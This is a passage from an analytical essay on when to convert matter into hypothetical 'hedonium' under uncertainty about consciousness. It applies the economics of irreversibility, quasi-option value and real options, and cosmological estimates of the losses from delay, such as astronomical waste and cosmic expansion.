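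A complete answer reverses the decision again:

| | No news | Signal (0 or 0.2) | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting now | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Holding | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Better act | Hold | Convert | Hold |

QOV is 0 for the signal and 0.07 for the complete answer, so it is never negative in this table. But the person who has converted gains more from both, 0.05 from the signal and 0.09 from the complete answer. The test fails because the graph of D bends upward at a credence of 0.1 and downward at 0.3. It is flat at −0.2 up to 0.1, rises to 0 at 0.3 and is flat from there on.

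At the running example's credence of 0.6, the irreversibility effect still favors waiting, though less strongly. A complete answer would be worth 0.12 to someone who had held and 0.04 to someone who had converted on these terms. With a complete answer, the effect reverses only at credences below 0.125, so the failure concerns people who think hedonium is probably not conscious but have some other reason to build it.

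The effect also requires that reversal would sometimes be worth doing. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the relevant irreversibility is economic, not technical. In their example, the owners of a lakeside steel mill could later turn it into a bowling alley that doesn't pollute, but the mill's reversibility depends on whether the planner expects that this could ever be worth doing. By that standard, conversion can be irreversible even if an engineer could undo it. The 80% test can lower the credence from 0.6 to no less than 0.27, and nobody would give up hedonium with an expected value of 0.27 to recover 0.1. The possibility of reversal therefore changes nothing for someone who expects only that test.

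The direction of the effect is also ambiguous when irreversibility sets in late. In Fisher and Hanemann's three-period model of a polluted lake, the damage becomes permanent only if the planner fails to act twice in a row. A planner who passes up the first chance can still use what they learn before the second, so the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for acting at once. Fisher and Hanemann guess that it usually strengthens the case, but they leave the question to case studies. The same ambiguity would arise with hedonium that people could dismantle easily for a century but never afterwards.

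Mäler considers land that a planner can restore at a fixed cost per unit, and finds that Epstein's condition fails there too. He also claims that the irreversibility effect returns if the cost of restoration rises smoothly from zero. That claim does not follow, because he checks the curvature of the marginal value of development with respect to the amount of development, whereas Epstein's test concerns its curvature with respect to beliefs.

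Being able to reverse a decision also affects how much people investigate before making it. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2025) models a buyer choosing between a familiar product and a new one of unknown quality. The buyer can pay for information before choosing and can return the new product for a fee. The option to return it leads the buyer to investigate less beforehand. A low fee leads to an earlier choice, while a high fee favours the familiar product. If the model carries over, people who believe that conversion is easy to undo will tend to do less research before converting, which would be harmful if they were wrong.

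### Lessons from climate economics

Economists had to take these complications seriously in climate policy, because greenhouse gases accumulate and cutting emissions requires expensive equipment. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad 1996) describes two irreversibilities that favor opposite policies. A planner who expects to learn more about the damage may want to emit less now in case it turns out to be severe and permanent, but may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the damage turns out to be mild and the equipment a waste. De Lara lists Pindyck (2000) and Fisher and Narain (2003) among those who also stress the second, economic irreversibility.

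Holding matter could also require sunk investment, such as storage that becomes useless once the matter is converted. In the all-or-nothing case, this cannot reverse the irreversibility effect. The storage makes holding less valuable, and might make it a mistake, but J(0, *p*) is still convex and J(1, *p*) is still a straight line. At worst, if the storage left the matter with only one possible use, QOV would fall to zero and the prospect of news would favour neither act. Kolstad's conflict could reverse the effect when conversion is partial or reversible, because news then has value after either act.

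Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that the prospect of learning can raise present emissions even in a textbook model. In this model, each period's emissions bring benefits with diminishing returns, and damage depends on total emissions. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, report that learning raises early emissions if all the benefit and damage functions are quadratic, has no effect on them with suitably chosen logarithmic functions, and lowers them with certain square-root functions.

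It would be wrong to carry the sign over to hedonium. Suppose that someone converts an amount *a* early and *b* later, that the later conversion costs *b*²/2, and that, if hedonium is conscious, one more unit is worth 1 minus the total already converted. Leave out the other use to keep things simple. At credence *p*, the best later amount is

*b* = *p*(1 − *a*)/(1 + *p*).

An extra unit converted early is worth *p*(1 − *a* − *b*) in the later period, which equals *p*(1 − *a*)/(1 + *p*). This expression is concave in *p*, so the prospect of news about *p* lowers early conversion. The climate model also uses quadratic functions but gives the opposite result.

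Attitudes to risk can also change the direction of the effect. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider people who consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage proportional to their total consumption. Expecting better information later has two opposing effects on how much they consume now. They will make better decisions later, so they can worry less about the future and consume more now. But those decisions will also depend more on what they learn, which makes the future less predictable and leads cautious people to consume less now.

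The second effect is stronger when prudence exceeds twice risk aversion. For a utility function *v*, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much somebody saves because the future is risky. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, the condition holds when γ is below 1. In one of their simulations γ is 0.5, and improving information from none to the highest quality they tried cuts early consumption from 10 to 4. If people also cannot remove the toxic stock later, early consumption falls below 2. With γ at 2, better information raises early consumption when the stock is removable and has no consistent effect when it isn't. Economists' estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

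The running example assumes no risk aversion, so it leaves out this conflict. The conflict would matter to someone who plans to convert in stages, fears that hedonium might suffer, and minds each further unit of suffering more than the last. For them, expecting to learn more could be a reason to convert more in the first stage. Gollier and colleagues show that when the unknown has only two possible values, such as whether or not hedonium is conscious, comparing prudence with risk aversion is enough to determine the direction of this effect for any utility function. With three possibilities, such as pleasure, suffering and no experience, the comparison is enough only for small risks or for a special family of utility functions.

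### How general the effect is

Salanié and Treich worked out exactly when the direction is the same for every possible signal. Let the payoff be U, the early amount *a*, the later amount *b* and the unknown fact θ, with subscripts for derivatives. Their theorem covers problems where *b* can vary smoothly and no hard limit binds. The direction can be the same for every signal only if there are quantities *d* and *M*, depending on *a* and *b* but not on θ, such that

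U*ₐᵦ* + U*ᵦᵦ* *d* = *M* U*ᵦ* for every θ,

where the subscript β stands for the later amount *b*. If so, better information raises the early amount when *M* plus the derivative of *d* with respect to *b* is always positive, and lowers it when that sum is always negative. In the two-stage conversion model above, the sum is −2/(1 − *a*), which is negative for any *a* below 1 and agrees with the direct calculation.

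Most payoff functions do not satisfy the equation, and Salanié and Treich conclude that "ambiguity is the rule". Arrow and Fisher's classic result about forests assumes that the planner can never replant, which amounts to an infinite cost of going back and no cost of going forward. If the cost instead rises smoothly, the direction of the effect depends on fine details of how it rises. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, likewise accept that the irreversibility effect fits common sense but think it gives precaution only a weak economic basis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, by contrast, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

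Salanié and Treich also question the usual explanation, that news favours whichever act keeps more options open. They argue that it favours the act after which a mistake would lose more value, because a well-informed person makes fewer mistakes. This fits the case of partial reversal. At a credence of 0.1, the likely mistake is giving up on hedonium that is in fact conscious. The loss is 0.9 for someone who has converted and then reverses, and 0.7 for someone who has held and then chooses the other use. A complete answer is worth more to the person who converted.

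Conversion in stages is also easier to analyze when the only uncertainty is a yes-or-no question about consciousness. The expected payoff then depends on beliefs through a single number, the credence, and the theorem's equation generally has a solution if the later choice is a single amount. One can then calculate the sign of the effect, although it may still vary with the amount already converted. The possibility of suffering adds a second number, and a solution is no longer guaranteed. Someone who plans to convert gradually and worries about suffering would have to work out the effect separately for each kind of research they expect, because the prospect of a consciousness detector and the prospect of a pain detector could change the best size of the first stage in opposite directions.

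## Real options and the strength of case needed to convert

The analysis so far has assumed that news about consciousness arrives all at once, so the decision-maker only has to choose whether to wait for it. Research more often produces weak evidence gradually, and the decision-maker must then decide how strong the case for conversion has to be before they stop waiting. Economists have a standard model for the same question about business investments, but it needs several changes to fit hedonium.

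### A threshold for irreversible investment

The model goes back to McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Dixit and Pindyck popularised it in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm can pay a cost *I* at any time to get a project worth *V*, and can never get the cost back. The value of the project changes randomly from moment to moment:

d*V* = α*V* d*t* + σ*V* d*z*.

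Here α is the expected growth rate, σ is the volatility, and d*z* is a random shock that averages zero. The firm knows the project's current value but not its future value.

The solution, which Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, derives in two ways, also depends on the interest rate *r* and the payout rate δ. The payout rate is the yearly income from a finished project as a fraction of its value. A firm that is still waiting to invest goes without this income, so δ measures the cost of waiting. The firm should invest once *V* reaches

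*V*\* = β*I*/(β − 1), where

β = 1/2 − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2*r*/σ²}.

The first formula comes from supposing that the firm plans to invest when the value *V* reaches some level *M*. That may take a long time or never happen, so a dollar paid then is worth only (*V*/*M*)^β dollars today, and the plan is worth (*M* − *I*)(*V*/*M*)^β. Raising *M* by 1% increases the eventual gain but shrinks (*V*/*M*)^β by about β%, and the two effects balance at *M* = β*I*/(β − 1). Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe this as a choice between a larger benefit and an earlier one. They compare it to setting a price, where a higher price earns more per sale but loses customers.

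In the standard case, the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and the volatility is 20%. Then β is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the cost is 1 and the project is worth 1.5, investing now gains 0.5, while waiting for the value to reach 2 is worth 0.5625. With a volatility of 30%, the project must be worth 2.8 times its cost. With a volatility of 20% and a payout rate of 8%, it must be worth 1.4 times its cost. As the payout rate rises further, the threshold approaches the cost, and the usual cost-benefit test becomes correct.

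In the running example, conversion has an expected value of 0.6 and gives up another use worth 0.3. If these were the *V* and *I* of the standard case, the value of conversion would be exactly high enough to justify it.

### Waiting forever

As the payout rate falls towards zero, β falls towards 1 and the threshold grows without limit. With the other numbers as in the standard case, the project must be worth 6.4 times its cost at a payout rate of 1%, and 60 times at 0.1%. At a payout rate of zero, Pindyck writes, "one would never invest", however valuable the project.

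This is a problem for very patient people. Suppose someone cares about the future as much as the present and has resources that never dwindle. A project costs 1 and is now worth 2, and its value may grow or dwindle, with expected growth of zero. The chance that it ever reaches a higher level *M* is then 2/*M*. Investing now gains 1. Waiting for the value to reach 4 gives a 50% chance of gaining 3, which is worth 1.5. Waiting for 8 is worth 1.75, and waiting for 100 is worth 1.98. No best plan exists, because a more patient plan is always better, but a person who keeps switching to the more patient plan never invests and gains nothing.

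Firms avoid this problem because they always lose something by waiting. Someone who could hold matter for millions of years might not avoid it so easily.

### The bad news principle

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, published in a journal in 1983) concludes that an investor should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next news will reveal the investment as a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The chance of good news is no reason to wait, because an investor who received it would invest anyway.

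Under the running example's assumptions, with a 5% holding cost and a complete answer due in a year, the quasi-option value (QOV) is 0.114, which is the probability of a mistake times its size. This value comes entirely from the possibility that hedonium is not conscious, and it exceeds the 0.03 lost by waiting.

A project's expected value is therefore a poor guide to when to start it. Even a very promising project may have to wait, while a barely worthwhile one should start at once if no news could turn it into a mistake. In another example, from *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004), a government caps only profits above the level at which a firm would invest. The cap makes the project less valuable but doesn't change the profit level at which the firm should invest.

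The principle needs a qualification for conversion. If conscious hedonium were worth 2 instead of 1, the gain from waiting would still be 0.114, but the loss from delay would double to 0.06, because the holding cost is a fraction of everything the matter could produce. If conscious hedonium were worth more than 3.8, converting immediately would be better. This effect does not arise in Bernanke's model, where delay raises the cost of construction by an amount that does not depend on the return. Someone who thinks hedonium would be astronomically good therefore has a reason to hurry, provided that there is a holding cost and that failure would only waste the matter.

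Bernanke also shows why two people with the same estimate may need to act differently. He compares an investor's beliefs to an urn of white and black marbles, where each observation adds a marble. One more marble noticeably changes the proportions in an urn of six white and four black, but hardly changes them in an urn of 600 and 400, so the investor with the fuller urn has less reason to wait. Similarly, someone whose credence of 0.6 rests on philosophical arguments that no experiment would change has little reason to wait.

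### How a credence differs from a price

The most serious problem with using Dixit and Pindyck's threshold for hedonium is that it assumes a value with no upper limit, such as a price, and a credence cannot exceed 1. Even if hedonium is certainly conscious, converting a unit is worth only 1, which is 3.3 times the value of the other use. With a volatility of 20% and both rates at 1%, the threshold is 3.7 times the value of the other use. Anyone who applied it literally would refuse to convert even after learning that hedonium was conscious, which makes no sense because there would be nothing left to wait for.

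A price can also keep fluctuating forever, while a credence about a fixed fact tends to settle. *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning*, by Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal (2018), models an oil field with both kinds of uncertainty. The price of oil keeps moving, but the amount of oil in the ground is fixed, and the investor's estimates of it change less and less often. Conversion could involve both kinds too. Whether hedonium is conscious is a fixed fact, but the amount engineers can make from a tonne of matter might keep changing for a long time.

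A decision-maker's credence can settle without converging to the truth. *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* (Gierens and Neumann, 2025) models an investor who does not know which of two growth rates a project's profits have. The investor's credence converges to the truth because the average growth of profits eventually reveals the true rate. Nobody knows whether any stream of evidence does the same for consciousness. If none does, a decision-maker's credence might settle permanently at 0.7.

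The second difference is that no market prices the risk. Pindyck shows why this matters with a version of the widget factory in which every amount is halved, so that building costs $800. A firm that has the right to build the factory, and also bets against the price of 8.5 widgets, ends the year in the same position whether the price rises or falls. Because the combination is riskless, it must earn the riskless interest rate. This implies that the right to build is worth $386, and nobody has to decide how much to discount for risk. But the method requires a traded asset whose price moves exactly with the value of the project, and no share or commodity becomes more valuable as evidence accumulates that hedonium would be conscious.

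Without such an asset, the same formulas hold for any discount rate, but Pindyck points out that no theory identifies the correct one. For conversion, adding to the physical holding cost because sooner seems better than later is an ethical choice, and the threshold depends more on that choice when the total rate is lower.

The last difference, that the payoff is moral value rather than money, matters less than one might expect. Bernanke allows returns in utility as well as dollars, and so does Fisher in his comparison of option values. The mathematics requires only amounts that we can add and average, as the running example already assumes. But unlike moral value, money earns interest while a firm waits to spend it. In the standard case, doubling only the interest rate raises the threshold from 2 to 2.8 times the cost, because the firm can leave its money in the bank for longer.

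For conversion, the interest rate and the payout rate both equal the holding cost *c*, because a credence has no expected growth. Someone who expected their credence to rise would already have raised it. Doubling the holding cost therefore doubles both rates, which lowers the threshold to 1.6 in the standard case.

### A threshold on credence

Several recent models replace the fluctuating price with a fixed unknown fact. In the simplest case considered by Tolonen-Weckström (2026), in *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem*, a project is either good or bad, and an investor watches a noisy stream of evidence about which it is. The signal-to-noise ratio ρ measures how informative the stream is. The investor's credence *p* that the project is good changes according to

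d*p* = ρ*p*(1 − *p*) d*W*,

where d*W* is again a random shock. The credence moves most when it is near 0.5 and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 1.

Let *K* be the break-even credence, at which investing has an expected value of zero. The investor should invest once the credence reaches

*b* = γ*K*/(γ + *K* − 1), where γ = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2*r*/ρ²).

This γ is the β of the earlier model when the interest and payout rates are equal and ρ takes the place of the volatility. The threshold can be rearranged as

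*b*/(1 − *b*) = γ/(γ − 1) × *K*/(1 − *K*).

The multiple that Dixit and Pindyck apply to a project's value applies here to the odds that the project is good. In the standard case the multiple is 2. If the break-even credence is 0.3, the odds must rise from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises the credence required to invest to 0.46. Even a multiple of 202 raises it only to 0.99. As learning slows to nothing, the multiple approaches 1 and the investor should act on the expected value.

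Tolonen-Weckström's investor loses nothing by staying out of a bad project, but someone holding matter in reserve forgoes its other use, and so needs a second, lower threshold at which to give up on hedonium. The buyer in the model by Xu and colleagues is in a similar position, and investigates a new product as long as the choice between it and the familiar one remains close enough.

The same method gives both thresholds for the running example. The table assumes a starting credence of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.2, which means evidence arrives slowly. A year of evidence is like a test that is right 54% of the time, and matching the 80% test takes about 71 years. For comparison, the table also gives results for a price that starts at twice the cost of the investment, with 20% volatility and no expected growth.

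| Holding cost per year | Price: invest at this multiple of cost | Price: chance of ever investing | Credence: choose other use below | Credence: convert above | Credence: chance of ever converting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 100% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 100% |
| 1% | 3.7 | 54% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 9% | 0.03 | 0.84 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 202 | 1% | 0.002 | 0.98 | 61% |

At a holding cost of 1%, the decision-maker should convert immediately, even though at the same cost it was worth waiting ten years for a complete answer, because slow evidence is worth much less than a prompt answer. The thresholds depend only on the ratio of the holding cost to ρ². If evidence accumulated ten times as fast, so that matching the 80% test took about seven years, the thresholds at a holding cost of 1% would be 0.03 and 0.84, and holding would be better than converting immediately.

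The table also shows that as the holding cost falls, an investor who watches a price becomes less and less likely ever to invest. Someone who watches a credence waits longer for a stronger case and makes fewer mistakes, but their chance of converting falls only towards 60%, the probability that hedonium is conscious.

When holding is free, someone who insisted on certainty would still wait forever, because, as Gierens and Neumann note, a credence strictly between 0 and 1 never reaches either end in a finite time. But insisting on certainty would gain them almost nothing. Acting when the credence reaches 0.99 or 0.01 is worth 0.715, compared with 0.72 for a complete answer, and takes about 220 years on average at the assumed pace of research. If the uncertain quantity is a price instead of a credence, a patient plan can also come close to the upper limit, but only through a small chance of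 an enormous gain.

All of this assumes that evidence keeps coming in at a steady rate. If research stalls, there is no longer any reason to hold.

### Thresholds for converting in stages

Other models let the investor commit gradually. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) assumes that evidence arrives faster the more one has already invested. Under certain conditions on how much faster it arrives, the best plan is to invest a little more each time the credence reaches a new high, and to do nothing when it falls. If every unit of hedonium is worth the same, this effect on learning is the only reason to convert in stages, since the first units speed up the arrival of evidence about whether to convert more.

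Tolonen-Weckström's full model has a similar feature. Each partial investment gives the investor access to past records that outsiders cannot see, as when a company buys a stake in another and can then inspect its books. In one numerical example with ten equal stages and a break-even credence of 0.5, the thresholds for the first three stages are below 0.5, so the investor should accept an expected loss on those stages to gain information. The threshold for the last stage is the same as in the simple case, because the records can't improve any later decision. Better public evidence raises the thresholds, since the investor can then learn more without committing anything.

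Gierens and Neumann's model is useful if the technology is changing as well. Their investor learns about an unknown growth rate by watching profits fluctuate, and should invest when current profits exceed a threshold. This threshold is lower the more confident the investor is of the higher growth rate. By analogy, the credence someone needs before converting matter would depend on the technology, and would fall as engineers found ways to make more hedonium from the same matter.

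## What conversion makes irreversible and what waiting costs

The models above assume that a decision-maker can't reverse a conversion and that unconverted matter loses a fixed fraction of its value every year. Both assumptions are simplifications. People could undo part of a conversion if they were willing to spend the resources, and some of the losses from waiting are also permanent.

### What nobody can get back after converting

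If the owners of a lump of hedonium changed their minds, they could take it apart and build something else, because most of its atoms would still be there. But they could not recover the usable energy it had already used, and the dismantling and rebuilding would use more.

How much energy hedonium uses depends on how it computes. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. A reversible computer can run every step backwards, so it erases nothing and avoids this limit. But even such a computer must use energy to create blank memory and correct errors, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Well-designed hedonium might therefore use its energy very slowly, and anyone who stopped it early would still have most of the energy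 left.

How reversible conversion is also depends on the power source. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole turns 5.7% of its mass into light on the way. Nobody can build anything from matter that has fallen in. Hedonium that ran on black holes would get far more energy out of each tonne, but it would leave much less matter for anyone who wanted to reverse the decision.

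Reversing a conversion therefore leaves less energy for the other use. As an invented example, suppose that building hedonium takes 10% of a unit's original energy, dismantling it takes another 10%, and running it takes 1% a year. Reversing the conversion after one year leaves 79% of the energy, so the other use is worth 0.237 instead of 0.3. It is worth 0.09 after 50 years and nothing after 80.

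If a complete answer about consciousness is certain to arrive in one year, a person facing these prices could convert now and reverse if the answer is no. Holding is then better only if the holding cost is below about 4%, compared with just under 17% when conversion is permanent. The option to reverse at a price therefore weakens the case for holding, and it overturned that case in the earlier example with a credence of 0.1. But if the hedonium turns out to be conscious and happy, dismantling it would end an enormous number of happy minds, which may be wrong however little it costs.

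### Astronomical waste

Waiting also causes permanent losses, which Bostrom called astronomical waste in 2003. Stars shine into empty space, and nobody can collect that light afterwards. Pablo and Leo work through the numbers in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Each star's energy could power some 10⁴² computations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so the stars could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. Even assuming, more cautiously, that each star supports ten billion biological people, Bostrom found that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

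Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of their potential value, while a catastrophe could destroy all of it. Lowering that risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. A mistaken conversion is more like the catastrophe than the delay, because it wastes all the matter converted.

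Ord calculates the fraction of reachable galaxies that a civilisation loses for each year it delays setting out. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the annual loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or roughly 1 part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies out of 20 billion.

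Waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group remain reachable. These percentages are much the same for any travel speed above 2% of the speed of light. Ord concludes that waiting millions of years would be worthwhile if it made a perceptible difference to what the civilisation did in each galaxy.

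Pablo and Leo also report a rougher estimate that Paul Christiano made in 2013. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so it would be surprising if natural processes destroyed much more than 1 part in 10 billion of its potential each year. That guess seems to fit what astronomers know about the expansion of space and the burning of stars.

These figures depend on unsettled cosmology. Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (García-García, Ferreira and Wolf, 2026) reviews the evidence that the density changes. The strength of that evidence originally ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernovae included. A recalibration has since lowered the highest figure to 3.2, and one group that studied many combinations of data found no evidence of change. *Dark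 energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions the remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse.

If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, Ord's limit on reachable galaxies could disappear, and setting out late would lose less. A collapse, or an expansion violent enough to tear atoms apart, would instead impose a deadline. But each year of delay would lose at least one part in a million only if that deadline were within about a million years.

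### Settling late and converting late

Ord's figure measures how much is lost by setting out late. A civilisation that has already reached a galaxy does not lose it by leaving its matter unconverted. Setting out may also take little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that about six hours of the sun's output, less than one ten-trillionth of its lifetime total, would be enough to start settling every galaxy within reach. Their probes each carry a machine weighing about 30 grams, which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself. A civilisation could therefore claim the galaxies first and leave nearly all of their matter unconverted while it studied consciousness.

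Coordinating the settlers would be harder. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if settlement spreads at more than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the final volume can never send a signal home. The figure follows from Ord's geometry. If the settlers travel at a fraction *f* of the speed of light, the share of their final volume that can still signal home is

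1/(1 + *f*)³.

This is one half at *f* = 0.26 and 17% at *f* = 0.8. More messages get through in the other direction. By the same geometry, if researchers at home made a discovery about consciousness three billion years from now, their broadcast would still eventually reach every settler who had left today at 80% of the speed of light. But the researchers would never find out what most of the settlers did with the discovery, and the settlers might ignore it.

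How much is lost by leaving matter unconverted also depends on whether its value is a stock or a flow. A tank of fuel is a stock because it can still be used next year, while sunlight is a flow because it is lost if it isn't used when it arrives. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) makes a related distinction about the end of humanity. If the end comes at a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, a civilisation that develops a year late loses a year at its best. If the end comes when the civilisation has used up its resources, starting a year late also postpones the end by a year. Hedonium that runs on starlight is like the first case, and hedonium that runs on stored energy is like the second.

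Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the sun loses about 0.07% of its mass as light over a lifetime of about 10 billion years. Someone who can use only sunlight therefore loses about 1 part in 10 billion of the lifetime supply with each wasted year. Someone who could feed the sun's matter to a black hole and collect 5.7% of its mass as light would lose only about 1 part in 800 billion.

### Waiting for a colder universe

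Unconverted matter might even become more valuable with time. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations have a reason to aestivate, meaning to stay dormant through a warm period. By Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. The coldest place to get rid of heat will eventually be the background radiation that fills space, which is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could carry out about 10³⁰ times as many erasures, so the mass of the Earth would power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe would today.

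Nothing improves after the temperature stops falling, so the dormant civilisation has a reason to wake up. This plan therefore avoids the problem of the investor who always gains by waiting longer.

Growth by a factor of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years averages only about 1 part in 20 billion a year. Any larger annual risk of losing the reserve would cancel the whole gain. Losing 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies each year would also more than cancel it, so anyone planning to wait should settle those galaxies first.

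Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that even this small gain does not exist at present. They measure a civilisation's resources in negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The universe is full of objects at different temperatures, and an engine running between two of them can power the erasures and push the disorder into the colder one until their temperatures are equal. This uses up the temperature difference without waste, so waiting would not improve it. Sandberg and colleagues had tacitly assumed that a computer must get rid of its disorder by heating the background radiation.

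Waiting becomes worthwhile only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to a uniform temperature. A civilisation that then used each small drop in the background temperature as it came would gain almost nothing, while one that waited for the lowest temperature would gain a great deal. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model assumes an infinitely large background, and that a finite one might undermine both sides of the argument.

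The rebuttal is more convincing than the original argument because it shows which assumption produces the multiplier and why the present universe does not satisfy it. Ord treats the multiplier as an upper bound, and he also doubts that anyone could achieve it, because reliable hardware may be impossible at such temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their argument would not apply to value that does not come from computation. If biological naturalists are right, hedonium has to be something like living tissue, which would not work near absolute zero.

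The debate also bears on what makes a conversion irreversible. In Bennett and colleagues' account, a civilisation can still reverse the process if it keeps its waste heat in matter it controls, but not if it lets the heat escape into space. Two conversions of matter into hedonium could therefore produce the same amount of pleasure but differ greatly in how much they permanently destroy.

### The break-even rule

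The holding cost *c* can therefore range from less than one part in a hundred billion to several percent a year, depending on what it includes. The running example's assumed values give a simple, illustrative rule for how likely an answer about consciousness must be to justify waiting.

Write *q* for the annual chance of resolution, the probability that a given year settles whether hedonium would be conscious. Someone who holds a unit for one more year has a chance *q* of getting the answer, which raises the unit's value from 0.60 to 0.72. If no answer comes, they can still convert for 0.60. After the holding cost, the plan is worth

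(1 − *c*)(0.60 + 0.12*q*),

which is more than the 0.60 from converting now when

*q* > 5*c*/(1 − *c*).

When *c*, the loss from holding for a year, is small, holding is worthwhile if the annual chance of resolution is more than about five times *c*. The choice is the same every year until the answer arrives, so anyone who should hold for one year should keep holding until then.

| Reason for the holding cost | Holding cost per year | Chance of resolution needed per year | Average wait at that chance |
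|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted sunlight, if black holes can supply energy | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 160 billion | 160 billion years |
| Christiano's rough estimate | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 2 billion years |
| Galaxies lost by setting out late | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion years |
| Risk of losing the reserve | 0.1% | 0.5% | 200 years |
| Discounting the future | 1% | 5% | 20 years |

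The third and fourth rows differ enormously. Someone who loses only galaxies by waiting should wait even if researchers are unlikely to settle the question in the next hundred million years. Someone who faces a 0.1% annual risk of losing the reserve should wait only if they expect an answer within a couple of centuries. These annual rates add together, and the small ones barely affect the total. A 1% discount rate and a 0.1% risk make 1.1%, and the loss of galaxies would increase that total by about one part in 55 million.

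Pablo and Leo make a similar comparison for humanity as a whole. Over a decade, failing to use the universe's resources might lose a billionth of their value, whereas a 0.1% risk of extinction or permanent collapse would lose a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times as much.

The multiple of five is the value of converting now divided by the quasi-option value, 0.60/0.12, so it changes with the decision-maker's beliefs. It rises to 30 at a credence of 0.9, because an answer would probably change nothing, and to 150 if instead the other use is worth only 0.01. It falls to 2.3 if there is also a 0.1 chance of suffering, as in the earlier example, and research would reveal it. It is 50 if the decision-maker is waiting for the test that is right 80% of the time rather than for a complete answer. Even at a multiple of 150, a 1 in 33 million chance of an answer each year would be enough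 to justify waiting if the only loss were of galaxies, but a 1% discount rate would make waiting pointless.

The 0.1% risk in the table covers theft, war, accidents and anything else that might take the reserve from its owners, on the assumption that converted matter is safe. But converting matter does not automatically protect it. If hedonium faced the same risk and began producing pleasure once built, each year's delay would still reduce the expected pleasure by 0.1%, because the whole schedule would move back by a year. The risk stops affecting the comparison only if the pleasure would come on the same dates either way, as it might if the machines were going to lie dormant until the universe was colder. The matter would then face the same dangers whether or not anyone had converted it.

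The rule also assumes that the chance of an answer is the same every year. If nobody can ever settle the question, *q* is zero, and no holding cost is low enough to justify waiting.

### Whether to discount future pleasure

A 1% discount rate matters far more than the expansion of the universe, so discounting needs good reasons. The best reason is danger, since, as Sandberg and colleagues observe, one may not survive to enjoy future benefits. But this is the same as the risk of losing the reserve, so a decision-maker who has already included that risk shouldn't count it again in the discount rate.

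People usually discount future money because money can be invested and grow, but unconverted matter earns no interest. Another reason is that future people may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them. But hedonium, as the running example defines it, produces the same amount of pleasure per unit whenever it runs.

That leaves pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less simply because it comes later. Someone who thinks public decisions should follow people's actual preferences has a reason to include it. A positive rate would also prevent a decision-maker from postponing forever, but a tiny rate would be enough for that, and the physical losses may already amount to one.

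The case against pure time preference is that a pleasure feels the same whenever it happens. Yet if we discount it at 1% a year, a pleasure a thousand years from now counts for less than one twenty-thousandth of the same pleasure today. Sandberg and colleagues, citing the philosopher John Broome, note that discounting the price of commodities can make sense even if discounting well-being does not. Forethought describes pure time preference as impatience and objects that it can justify a gain for people now by ignoring larger losses to people later.

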